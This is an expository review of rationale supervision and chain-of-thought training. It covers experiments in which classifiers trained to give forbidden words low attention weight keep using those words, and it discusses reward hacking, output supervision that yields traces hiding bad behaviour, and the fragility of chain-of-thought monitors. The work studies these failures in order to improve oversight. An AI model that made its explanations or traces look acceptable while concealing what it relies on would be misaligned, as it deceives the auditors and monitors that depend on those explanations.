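# What rationale supervision teaches about training on chain-of-thought reasoning

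## Training a model on explanations as well as answers

Rationale supervision trains a machine-learning model on reasons as well as answers. The people who label the training examples also mark or write down why each label is right, and the model is trained to match both the labels and the reasons. Researchers began using the method on text classifiers in 2007, hoping the extra information would let a model learn from fewer examples. Developers of large language models do something closely related when they train on, reward or penalize the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The older experiments are relevant to this practice because they found that a model can learn to produce the explanations people want without changing how it makes decisions.

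### One review and its highlighted words

A rationale is a reason for a label, marked or written by a human. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to highlight the words in a movie review labeled "negative" that would tell someone not to see the film. In one of their samples, the highlighted passage is a complaint that "the movie is so badly put together" that even a casual viewer may notice.

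Suppose the same review also names a director whose films critics usually pan. The name predicts the label but isn't a good reason for it. This report calls such a feature a cue. Training on labels alone doesn't favor a classifier that uses the complaint over one that uses the name, as long as both predict equally well. Real classifiers do rely on cues. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) cites one that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy by using words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host".

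One way to look for the words a classifier uses is to examine its attention weights. Many neural networks turn each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, then summarize the text as a weighted average of these lists. A token's attention weight is its share of that average. To calculate the weights, the network computes a score for each token, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so the weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

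An attribution is a score for how much an input feature contributed to an output. Some attributions come from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input. Others come from procedures such as LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results.

A model relies on a feature to the extent that changing or removing the feature changes the model's output. If deleting the director's name lowers the predicted probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.6, the classifier relied on the name, regardless of its attention weights.

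### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Most readers would accept a classifier's explanation if it highlighted "badly put together". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. If the director's name drove the prediction, the highlight is plausible but unfaithful. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation shows what the prediction was actually based on.

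Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. For the same reason, people cannot supply examples of faithful explanations for a model to learn from. A human rationale records why a person would choose the label, so a model that matches it gives explanations more like the annotator's. Checking whether those explanations accurately describe how the model works requires experiments on the model. Helpfulness to users is also poor evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

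*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, measured both plausibility and faithfulness on the same models. It measured plausibility by comparing a model's highest-scoring words with the human highlights, and faithfulness with two erasure tests. Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the model's predicted label falls when the supposedly important words are removed from the full text. A large drop means that the words mattered. Sufficiency is how much the probability falls when only those words are kept, so a small drop is better.

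On movie reviews, they ranked a single classifier's input words in several ways. The ranking by attention weight agreed better with the human highlights than the LIME ranking did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 (random rankings scored 0.259). The erasure test for comprehensiveness reversed the order, with an average drop of 0.187 for LIME's words and 0.129 for attention's. The two hardly differed on sufficiency. Both rankings described the same model and predictions, so by the comprehensiveness test, the ranking closer to the human highlights was the less accurate account of them.

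Erasure tests also have a weakness, which Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) point out in *What to Learn, and How*. A text with most of its words missing looks unlike anything in the training data, so the model may behave unpredictably on it. Some of a measured drop can therefore come from the unfamiliar input. This is one reason Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree seems right.

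### From highlighted phrases to reasoning traces

Zaidan and colleagues used rationales, in effect, to constrain what a linear classifier relied on. They made contrast copies of each training review, each with one highlighted passage deleted, and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original by a set margin. At the largest training size, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Most annotators needed roughly twice as long per review when they also marked rationales. They sometimes disagreed on what counted as a reason. One highlighted a sentence beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as grounds for a positive label, and another highlighted part of it as grounds for a negative one.

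Neural networks made it easier to train on the passages people had marked as rationales. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, trained a network to estimate how likely each sentence was to be a rationale, then weighted the sentences by that estimate when classifying the document. They described this as a form of supervised attention. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, converted human highlights into target attention weights and penalized a classifier for departing from them. Critics soon showed that a network can produce the required attention weights and still use words it was supposed to ignore. Meanwhile, other researchers penalized gradients instead, to make the model less sensitive to unwanted features.

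Camburu and colleagues used explanations written as sentences rather than highlights. In their task, a model must decide whether one statement implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first statement says that an adult holds a stick and the second says that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the annotator's explanation is that holding a stick means using one's hands. A network trained to output both the label and an explanation reached 83.96% accuracy on the labels, compared with 84.01% for the same network without explanations.

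*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) reviews this and similar studies and calls it "surprising and possibly concerning" that models could learn to write coherent explanations with no effect on task performance. Two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons, so the models may have changed what they relied on even though their accuracy stayed the same. But the unchanged accuracy gives no sign that learning to explain altered how they did the task.

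In later studies, the model wrote its own explanation before answering. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for thousands of questions. They kept the attempts that ended in the correct answer, trained the original model on them and repeated the cycle. The method scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, 12.5 percentage points higher than the same model trained to answer directly. They called the text the model wrote before its answer a rationale, but it is now usually called a chain of thought (CoT) or reasoning trace.

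A language model produces its answer with its own earlier words as part of the input, so it can work out part of the problem in the trace. This likely explains the gain, but it would not apply to a highlighted phrase.

STaR's handling of wrong answers raises the older worry again, though. When the model got a question wrong, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the correct answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led there. They then removed the hint from the training example, so the model trained on the text as if it had reached the answer unaided. This reasoning may be good, but it does not record how the model got its answer.

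### The objective that both practices share

Current language models learn to reason through two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on example texts, raising the probability it gives to each next token in them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or action, while a trace reward, which can also be a penalty, depends on the reasoning trace.

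Rationale supervision and supervised training on traces both fit one formula:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce, and λ (lambda) sets how much the explanation counts relative to the answer. Camburu and colleagues weighted the label at 0.6 and the explanation at 0.4, so λ was two thirds. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) writes STaR's objective as the probability of the trace and answer together, given the question. By the rules of probability, the corresponding loss is the sum of one term for the trace given the question and one for the answer given the question and the trace, so λ is 1.

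For reinforcement learning the signs turn round, because rewards are numbers to make large:

total reward = outcome reward + λ × trace reward

In these formulas, the task loss depends on the probability of the correct label, and the outcome reward depends on whether the final answer or action passes some check. The explanation loss and the trace reward depend on what the designer counts as the explanation. In text-targeted training, that is only the words. In mechanism-targeted training, the explanation term scores how the output responds to changes in the inputs or in the model's internal states, as the contrast copies of Zaidan and colleagues did. A target for attention weights falls between the two, since it scores an internal quantity but not the output's response to it. Neither formula depends on what the model would have predicted with the director's name missing, unless the designer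 builds in such a comparison.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) illustrates these terms. For mathematics and programming problems, DeepSeek-AI gave equal weight to an outcome reward for correct answers and a formatting reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Because the traces tended to mix languages, it added a shallow trace reward, equal to the proportion of words in the trace that belonged to the target language. This addition slightly lowered performance.

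For general requests, DeepSeek-AI scored helpfulness only on the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, but it scored harmlessness on the entire response, including the reasoning. Other developers use the length of the reasoning in their rewards. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 survey of attempts to reproduce the model, describes one scheme that favors longer reasoning when the answer is wrong and shorter reasoning when it is right.

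A reward that depends only on a model's final output can also change its reasoning trace. During training, DeepSeek-R1 made 16 attempts at each question. The algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the group's average and adjusted the probability of the whole attempt, including both the trace and the answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model to give safe-looking outputs can produce traces that hide bad behavior, even when the scorer has no access to the trace. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking traces too. A safe-looking trace may also make a safe-looking output more likely, so that training reinforces both.

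Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned scoring models on its reasoning problems because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. Scoring reasoning traces by their wording risks a similar problem, since a model could improve the wording without changing the decision behind it.

The stakes are higher for reasoning traces than for movie reviews because developers want to use traces for oversight. A monitor is a model or program that reads traces, actions or internal states to flag misbehavior. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that traces offer a fragile view of a model's reasoning, which could be lost to technical and commercial pressures. Developers can also train on traces by mistake.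 About 8% of traces reached the reward function during the training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

The central question is whether training that satisfies the explanation term, so that the highlights match or the trace scores well, also changes what the model relies on to produce its answers.

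### Three different things a developer might want

People who train on explanations often don't make their goal clear. They may want to change what the model relies on, so that the director's name stops affecting the verdict. They can test this by changing the name and checking whether the output changes, which doesn't require the model to produce an explanation.

Or they may want the model to report what it relies on. A classifier that still used the name and said so would meet this goal but fail the previous one. Accurate reports matter most for monitoring when the model is doing something wrong. Testing their accuracy means comparing them with the results of an intervention. For reasoning traces, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tests that alter the input or the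 trace from tests that intervene on the knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

The remaining goal is an explanation that looks right, which a model can produce without changing what it relies on or reporting it. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) pursued this goal explicitly. Crowd workers saw 166 movie reviews that two networks had both classified correctly, along with the three sentences each network had weighted most. They judged that the sentences from the rationale-trained network better supported the classification in 43% of cases, and those from a network with ordinary attention in 20%; the rest were ties. This is good evidence that the rationale-trained network's explanations were more plausible, but the study did not test whether deleting the sentences would have changed either network's classification.

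They looked at some reviews that both networks got wrong. The rationale-trained network tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong answer, while the other network more often highlighted evidence for the right one. They say the sample was too small to be conclusive. If the pattern is real, the less convincing highlights would have been more useful to a person checking these networks for errors.

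## How a model can meet an attention target and keep using forbidden words

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained text classifiers to give almost no attention to certain words. Most of the classifiers kept using those words, with little or no loss of accuracy. This matters for rationale supervision because a developer who wants a model to stop relying on a cue might well train it to give that cue a low attention weight.

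Researchers studying gender bias in occupation classifiers used the attention on words such as "she" and "he" as a sign of which words the predictions depended on. A company could defeat this kind of audit if it could lower the attention on those words without making its classifier any less biased.

### A penalty on attention

Pruthi and colleagues drew up a list of forbidden words for each task. Let a be the total attention weight that a model gives to the forbidden words in a text, so that a lies between 0 and 1. They added this penalty to the ordinary task loss:

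R = −λ log(1 − a)

The penalty is 0 when a = 0, 0.69λ when a = 0.5, and 2.3λ when a = 0.9, and it grows without limit as a approaches 1. The experiments used λ values of 0.1 and 1, with 0 for comparison.

Many networks compute several sets of attention weights side by side, each in a component called a head. For these networks they wrote two versions of the penalty. The mean-head version averages over all H heads, where a_h is the attention that head h gives to the forbidden words:

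R = −(λ/H) × the sum over heads of log(1 − a_h)

The max-head version counts only the head that attends most to the forbidden words:

R = −λ × the minimum over heads of log(1 − a_h)

The max-head penalty uses a minimum because log(1 − a_h) is most negative for the head that gives the forbidden words the most attention. Pruthi and colleagues had in mind an auditor who inspects the heads one at a time. If one head out of 12 gives the forbidden words 0.9 of its attention and the other 11 give them none, the mean-head penalty is only 0.19λ, while the max-head penalty is 2.3λ.

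### Four tasks that needed the forbidden words

To show that a penalized model still used the forbidden words, Pruthi and colleagues used four tasks that a model would do worse on without those words.

In occupation prediction, the model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. More than 80% of the surgeons in the data were men. The researchers strengthened this link between gender and occupation by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians, and they forbade words that indicate gender. In gender identification, they labeled Wikipedia biographies "male" or "female" by their pronouns alone, then forbade the pronouns. For sentiment analysis, they joined a sentence from a movie review to an unrelated opening sentence from Wikipedia and forbade every word of the review, so the permitted words were no help in predicting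 sentiment. The last task was to predict from a recommendation letter whether a graduate school had accepted the student. They forbade the percentile and rank the letter's writer had given the student.

The researchers trained three kinds of model. The simplest, the embedding model, gives each word a fixed list of numbers (its embedding) and takes the attention-weighted average. A BiLSTM processes the text forward and backward before computing attention, so the numbers for each word also reflect the words around it. BERT is a much larger network, already trained on a lot of text, that passes information between words through 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It classifies a text from a special marker placed at the start, and the penalty applied to that marker's attention. To keep information about the forbidden words from leaking into the others, the researchers blocked attention between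 forbidden and allowed words in every layer, but the marker could still attend to both.

They also trained each model on texts with the forbidden words deleted or neutralized, to see how well it could do without them. These are their results in percent, with λ at 1 and the mean-head penalty for BERT:

| Task | Model | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, with penalty | Forbidden attention, no penalty | Forbidden attention, with penalty |
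|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Embedding | 93.8 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 51.4 | 1.3 |
| Occupation | BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 50.3 | <0.01 |
| Occupation | BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 13.9 | <0.001 |
| Gender | Embedding | 66.8 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| Gender | BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | <0.000001 |
| Gender | BERT | 72.8 | 100 | 99.9 | 80.8 | <0.001 |
| Sentiment | Embedding | 48.9 | 70.7 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 8.7 |
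| Sentiment | BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 61.0 | 77.7 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment | BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 59.0 | <0.001 |
| Letters | Embedding | 74.2 | 77.5 | 76.9 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Letters | BiLSTM | 74.7 | 77.5 | 74.2 | 4.9 | <0.01 |
| Letters | BERT | 68.2 | 74.7 | 75.2 | 2.6 | <0.01 |

On occupation prediction, a penalty cut BERT's average attention to gender words from 13.9% to below 0.001%, but its accuracy stayed at 97.2%. With gender words removed from the text, accuracy was only 95.0%, so the penalized model was presumably still using them. That gap is small, about 110 of the 5,037 test biographies. Gender identification gives much stronger evidence, because BERT scored 99.9% with the penalty and 72.8% with the pronouns removed.

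The average over heads understates how much the ordinary BERT attended to gender words. In a typical biography, its most gender-focused head gave them 99.7% of its attention. The max-head penalty also brought that share below 0.001%, and accuracy was 97.4%.

Accuracy shows that a model used the forbidden words but not how many of its predictions depended on them. Swapping "she" for "he" in each biography and counting how often the prediction changed would test reliance more directly, but Pruthi and colleagues did not report doing this. For each model, they tested the version saved during training that put the least attention on forbidden words while staying within 2% of the original accuracy. The main result doesn't seem to depend on a lucky run, though. Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, repeated the experiments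 five times with different random starting points, and BERT averaged 97.3% accuracy on occupation prediction with 0.0007% of its attention on gender words.

### Where the penalty did cost accuracy

The sentiment task is the exception. With the penalty, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, and the embedding model's fell to 48.4%, which is no better than guessing. Pruthi and colleagues suspected that these models were too small to satisfy both parts of the loss. Habacker and colleagues tested this by enlarging the embeddings from 128 numbers to 256 and 512, but it didn't help. The largest BiLSTM's accuracy still fell from 76.2% to 57.3%.

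They suggested instead that the models had no substitutes for the forbidden words. Every word of the review was forbidden, whereas the occupation biographies still contained other signs of gender, such as the name "Mark". This can't be the whole explanation, because BERT kept its accuracy with the same review words forbidden. However, when Habacker and colleagues wrote their own version of BERT, its accuracy fell from about 91% to between 85% and 86%. Substitutes also can't explain why penalized models did so well on the biographies, because the comparison models, trained on biographies with neutral pronouns, could use names like "Mark" too and did worse.

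Distance may also have mattered. In a biography, a pronoun has allowed words right next to it, but in the sentiment task the nearest allowed word could be a sentence away, so a BiLSTM had to carry the information much further.

One recommendation-letter result looks like another exception, though Pruthi and colleagues don't count it as one. With the full penalty, the BiLSTM scored 74.2%, about the same as without access to the percentile and rank, so the penalty may have stopped the model from using them. An attention penalty can therefore change what a model relies on, at least when the model doesn't learn another way to use the information.

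Pruthi and colleagues found much the same pattern in networks that output a sequence of words. One toy task was to swap each pair of neighboring tokens in a list. An ordinary network put 94.5% of its attention on the input token it needed to copy next. A network trained with the penalty put 0.03% there and still got 99.8% of the tokens right. In English-to-German translation, the penalty cut attention on the matching English words from 20.6% to 1.1%, and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 24.4 to 20.6. A network with no attention scored only 14.9, so the attention mechanism was still helping even though it put little weight on the words being translated.

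### Ways around the penalty

A word's influence on the weighted average depends on both its attention weight and the numbers that weight multiplies, but the penalty applies only to the weight.

Suppose that "she" is represented by a single number, 2, and has an attention weight of 0.5. It contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the average, and the penalty is −λ log(0.5), or 0.69λ. Now suppose that training raises the number to 100 and lowers the weight to 0.01. The contribution is 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as before, but the penalty is −λ log(0.99), or 0.01λ. The penalty has fallen by more than 98% and "she" contributes exactly as much as it did. (The allowed words now share a weight of 0.99 instead of 0.5, so their numbers would have to shrink by about half to keep the whole average the same. Training can do that too.)

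The embedding model scores a word for attention by multiplying the numbers in its embedding by those of a learned "query" and adding up the products. A word can therefore have large numbers that push the classifier toward "female" and still get a low attention score, as long as those numbers don't match the query. Real embeddings in these experiments had 128 numbers, so there are many ways for this to happen. Pruthi and colleagues found that the embeddings of the forbidden pronouns grew considerably as this model trained.

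The BiLSTM didn't show this growth, and it has an easier way to use forbidden words. In a biography that begins "Ms. X practices medicine", the numbers it computes for "practices" can already carry the information that "Ms." came earlier. The model can then get the gender by attending to "practices", which is allowed.

Setting the trained gender-identification models' attention on pronouns to exactly zero separated the two workarounds, because it removed whatever the pronouns still contributed directly. The BiLSTM still got more than 99% of the biographies right. The embedding model dropped to about 50%, which is chance, since the two labels were equally common. That model had given pronouns at most 3.4% of its attention after the penalty, so nearly all of its answers had depended on this small remainder.

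Removing the pronouns from the text before the model reads it is a better check for hidden reliance than zeroing their attention weights, because the model then has no information from the pronouns to pass along. Zeroing the weights would have wrongly cleared the BiLSTM.

If one workaround is closed off, a model may find another. When Pruthi and colleagues retrained the same sequence network from a different random starting point, it sometimes learned a different workaround. Some networks attended one or two positions away from the token they needed, and others put all their attention on the first position.

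BERT probably had its own way to use the forbidden words. Habacker and colleagues learned from the original team that the penalty covered only the last of BERT's 12 layers, so the token that BERT classifies from could attend to gender words in the 11 earlier layers without any penalty. Neither team traced how the information actually traveled. Penalizing every layer would block that path, but the representations could still grow to offset small attention weights. Penalties on gradients instead target how the output responds to the words, though gradients can also be misleading.

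### What people concluded from the highlights

Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether the manipulated attention would mislead people. They showed three graduate students the predictions of BiLSTM occupation classifiers, with words highlighted according to their attention weights. Each student saw 50 examples from an ordinary classifier and 50 from one trained with the penalty. Another 50 came from a classifier trained by a method in Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), which pushes attention as far as possible from its usual pattern. All three classifiers used gender to reach about 96% accuracy.

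The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary classifier's predictions, but 0% of the predictions from both the penalized classifier and the one trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions. The average rating was 3.00 for the ordinary classifier, 2.67 for the penalized one and 1.00 for the one trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. That method tended to put all the attention on one uninformative word, whereas the penalty left it on sensible words such as "medicine".

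With three raters, the gap between 3.00 and 2.67 is one point in total, so it is weak evidence of whether people trust the two kinds of highlight equally. Habacker and colleagues decided not to repeat the study because the sample was so small. The difference between 66% and 0% is much larger, and the students agreed with each other almost perfectly. But the instructions told them that the highlighted words were thought to be responsible for each prediction, and they had little other information. The study is decent evidence that people will believe highlights presented as explanations. It didn't include a classifier that truly ignored gender, so it can't show whether people could distinguish one from a classifier that only appeared to.

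### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights in common networks mostly don't show what a model relies on. If so, it's no surprise that training can rearrange them so freely. They compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and the other on how far the output moves when the word is deleted. For BiLSTMs reading movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler network that passes no information between words before attention. They suspected that the BiLSTM's correlation was lower because it mixes information from neighboring words, which is also what let it get around the penalty.

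Jain and Wallace also froze trained networks and searched for very different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and got essentially the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that no trained network had ever produced these weights. Jain and Wallace had picked the weights separately for each text, and a typical movie review gave them perhaps 179 weights to adjust and one output to preserve. As a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole network to behave this way on every text, rewarding it for copying an ordinary network's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. This was harder than adjusting weights text by text, but it worked. On movie reviews, the new network's attention was very different from the original's, but it scored 0.905 on F1, a measure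 of classification accuracy, against the original's 0.902.

They then gave both sets of attention weights to a simple model that looks at each word in isolation. It scored 0.905 with the ordinary weights and 0.700 with the altered ones, which is worse than the 0.863 it got by weighting all words equally. This is good evidence that ordinary training puts some information about useful words into the attention weights. It also means that a different training objective can remove that information without changing the predictions.

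The two sides disagree about how much attention explains in an ordinary network, but both sets of results suggest caution about training on attention. Pruthi and colleagues point out that any insight from attention weights would depend on knowing the model's training objective. Some networks also perform almost as well without learned attention weights. On one set of news articles, Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed every weight to the same value, and the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. When the weights matter this little, a network can probably meet almost any attention target without changing its predictions.

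### When nobody is trying to deceive

One objection is that Pruthi and colleagues designed their experiments to make attention misleading. They penalized attention to words that the tasks needed. Ordinary rationale supervision trains a model to attend to words that support the label, and developers want the model to use those words. Jain and Wallace themselves named tying attention to human rationales as a promising way to improve it.

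The developer's motive can't make the difference, because it isn't part of the loss. Someone who sincerely wanted an occupation classifier to ignore gender might write the same penalty. They would probably also keep the version of the model with high accuracy and low attention to gender words, as Pruthi and colleagues did.

It matters more whether the two parts of the loss conflict. If the complaint that a movie is "badly put together" is enough to predict the label, attending to it doesn't reduce accuracy, and the model may well use it. But if the director's name adds some accuracy, the task loss still rewards using the name. The model can then attend to the complaint while getting the name's information by another route. Unfortunately, this is also when a developer most needs the supervision to work.

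Supervision that is meant to help has had mixed results. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained attention to match human rationales on two datasets. In one, the model judged whether one thing helps or harms another. For the sentence "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", an ordinary model attended to "Medicare" and the trained one attended to "hurt". To test faithfulness, they found the word whose removal most lowered the model's confidence, then counted how many words down the attention ranking it was. On correct predictions, the average fell from 8.46 words for the ordinary model to 2.02 for the trained one. Accuracy also rose by 8.3 points, but showing that the gain came from the words people had marked would require a control with random rationales.

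On the other dataset, which covers attitudes expressed in news articles, training attention to match human rationales made it more convincing but not faithful. Crowd workers preferred the trained attention 34.7% of the time and the ordinary attention 18.0% of the time, and the rest were draws. But the most influential word was an average of 16.98 steps down the attention ranking, which is worse than Zhong and colleagues expected from random attention. They suspect that the human highlights were too long and included words that weren't necessary for the prediction, such as the "over" in "dissatisfaction over".

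Attention supervision has had similar results in hate speech detection. *HateXplain* (2020) is a collection of social media posts in which annotators highlighted the offensive parts. Training a BiLSTM-type network on the highlights raised its overlap with them from 0.369 to 0.506. Comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, barely changed, from 0.278 to 0.281. Increasing the weight on the attention loss improved the match with human highlights but reduced comprehensiveness.

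In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) also got attention to agree better with human highlights, with little loss of accuracy on two of three datasets. They measured only plausibility. They found that the layers which mix information between words make plausible attention harder to achieve, and in early trials on BERT-like models they saw little hope of finding a single layer or head that gave plausible explanations.

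Researchers still train on attention in this way. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), which compares two such methods for hate speech, describes attention-based rationales as a "practical and widely adopted proxy for language-model self-explanations". In one of the methods, from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained one attention head in BERT to match the *HateXplain* highlights. A strict measure of overlap rose from 0.130 for an ordinary BERT to 0.539.

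Eilertsen and colleagues describe the resulting explanations as more faithful, and one of their two measures supports this. The highlighted words alone supported the prediction better than they did in the ordinary BERT. But comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction weakens when the highlighted words are removed, was slightly lower than in the ordinary BERT (0.417 against 0.447). The supervised head is one of 144 in BERT, and the loss does not constrain what the other 143 attend to.

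## Whether gains from human rationales come from the rationales

Models often become more accurate after rationale supervision, but that doesn't prove they learned anything from the rationales. An explanation loss also disturbs ordinary training, which alone can raise test accuracy if the model was relying too heavily on a cue. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, checked two well-known methods by replacing the human rationales with random numbers, and accuracy rose just as much. Other methods have since passed the same check, though with smaller gains.

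### Two methods for questions about images

Both methods are for visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a question about an image. The question's wording is often a strong cue to the answer. About 40% of questions that begin "what sport" have the answer "tennis" (Wu and Mooney, 2019, *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*), so a network can get many of them right without using the image. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this problem because the common answers differ between its training and test sets. For yes-or-no questions, "no" is more common in the training set and "yes" is more common in the test set.

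Both methods start from UpDn, a network that detects objects in the image and describes the region around each one as a list of numbers. It averages these lists, weighted by attention, and combines the result with the question to choose an answer. In Shrestha and colleagues' runs, UpDn scored 84.0% on the VQA-CPv2 training set and 40.1% on the test set.

In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to make UpDn depend more on the image. They used importance maps from an earlier experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred image until they could answer a question about it. A region's human score is the average importance inside it, divided by the sum of the averages inside and outside it. The network's score for a region is a gradient that measures how sensitive the correct answer is to that region.

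The HINT method penalizes every pair of image regions that people and the network rank in opposite orders. Suppose people marked some bananas as more important than the fruit stand behind them, but the network scores the bananas 0.2 and the stand 0.5. That pair adds 0.3 to the loss.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose gradients because supervising attention had failed. Using the human scores as attention targets gave 39.37% accuracy, compared with 39.49% for plain UpDn. They also masked regions one at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. The ranking of regions by this change had a correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and only 0.10 with attention. Their method, HINT, scored 46.73% with human maps for about 6% of the data. They concluded that it makes models "rely" on the regions people marked.

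Wu and Mooney's method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), needs only a set of objects that are likely to matter for each question, not a full ranking. It penalizes the network if objects outside the set affect the correct answer's score more than the most influential object inside it. It also tries to stop the right evidence from supporting wrong answers. For example, when asked "What is the man eating?", UpDn answered "hot dog", even though the region that most influenced that answer contained a banana. SCR finds wrong answers that score higher than the correct one and penalizes the network if the object in the set that most influences the correct answer's score affects the wrong answers' scores even more.

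SCR scored 49.5% with objects taken from written human explanations, and 48.5% when Wu and Mooney instead took the objects from the nouns in the question and answer. The noun-based sets contained only 57.1% of the objects in the explanation-based sets, so the explanations seemed to add little.

### Random and inverted targets

Shrestha and colleagues kept both methods' losses and changed the targets. Their inverted targets replaced each human score s with 1 − s, which pushed the network toward the regions people had found least useful. Their random targets gave each region a number between 0 and 1, either fixed throughout training or redrawn on every pass through the data. These are the average accuracies on VQA-CPv2 over five runs, in percent:

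| Targets | HINT, training set | HINT, test set | SCR, training set | SCR, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain UpDn) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

On the test set, every inverted or random version scored within 0.2 points of the version with human targets. The redrawn targets worked as well as the rest even though they contain nothing stable to learn. The versions with human targets also agreed with the others on about 90% of test questions, meaning both were right or both were wrong. Agreement with plain UpDn was 81% to 86%.

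Shrestha and colleagues then replaced the explanation loss with one that penalizes the network for giving any answer a high score, including the correct one. Using this loss on 1% of the training examples raised test accuracy to 48.9%, slightly higher than HINT achieved with human targets.

Most of the improvement came from yes-or-no questions. Plain UpDn got 41.1% of them right, while HINT got 65.2% with human targets and 66.9% with fixed random ones. Shrestha and colleagues think that all of these losses weaken the network's tendency to answer "no", which helps because "yes" is more common in the test set. This explanation fits the results on VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same from training to test and HINT with human targets lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

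On questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human targets and 45.1% with random ones, compared with 47.2% for plain UpDn. The overall averages don't show this gap because the random versions did better on yes-or-no questions. The human explanations may therefore have helped a little with open-ended questions, though the same gap for HINT was only 0.6 points.

Every version also did worse than plain UpDn on the training set. Shrestha and colleagues take this as further evidence that the networks weren't using the image better, since better use of the image should help on both the training and test sets. This argument is weaker than the one from random targets, because the question's wording does predict the training answers. A network that stopped using the wording would probably lose some training accuracy even if it used the image properly.

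They also measured grounding, meaning whether correct answers depended on the right part of the image. They counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region with the largest gradient was among the three that people had scored highest. Only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's passed. (With 36 regions per image, as in Wu and Mooney's setup, a region picked at random would pass about 8% of the time.)

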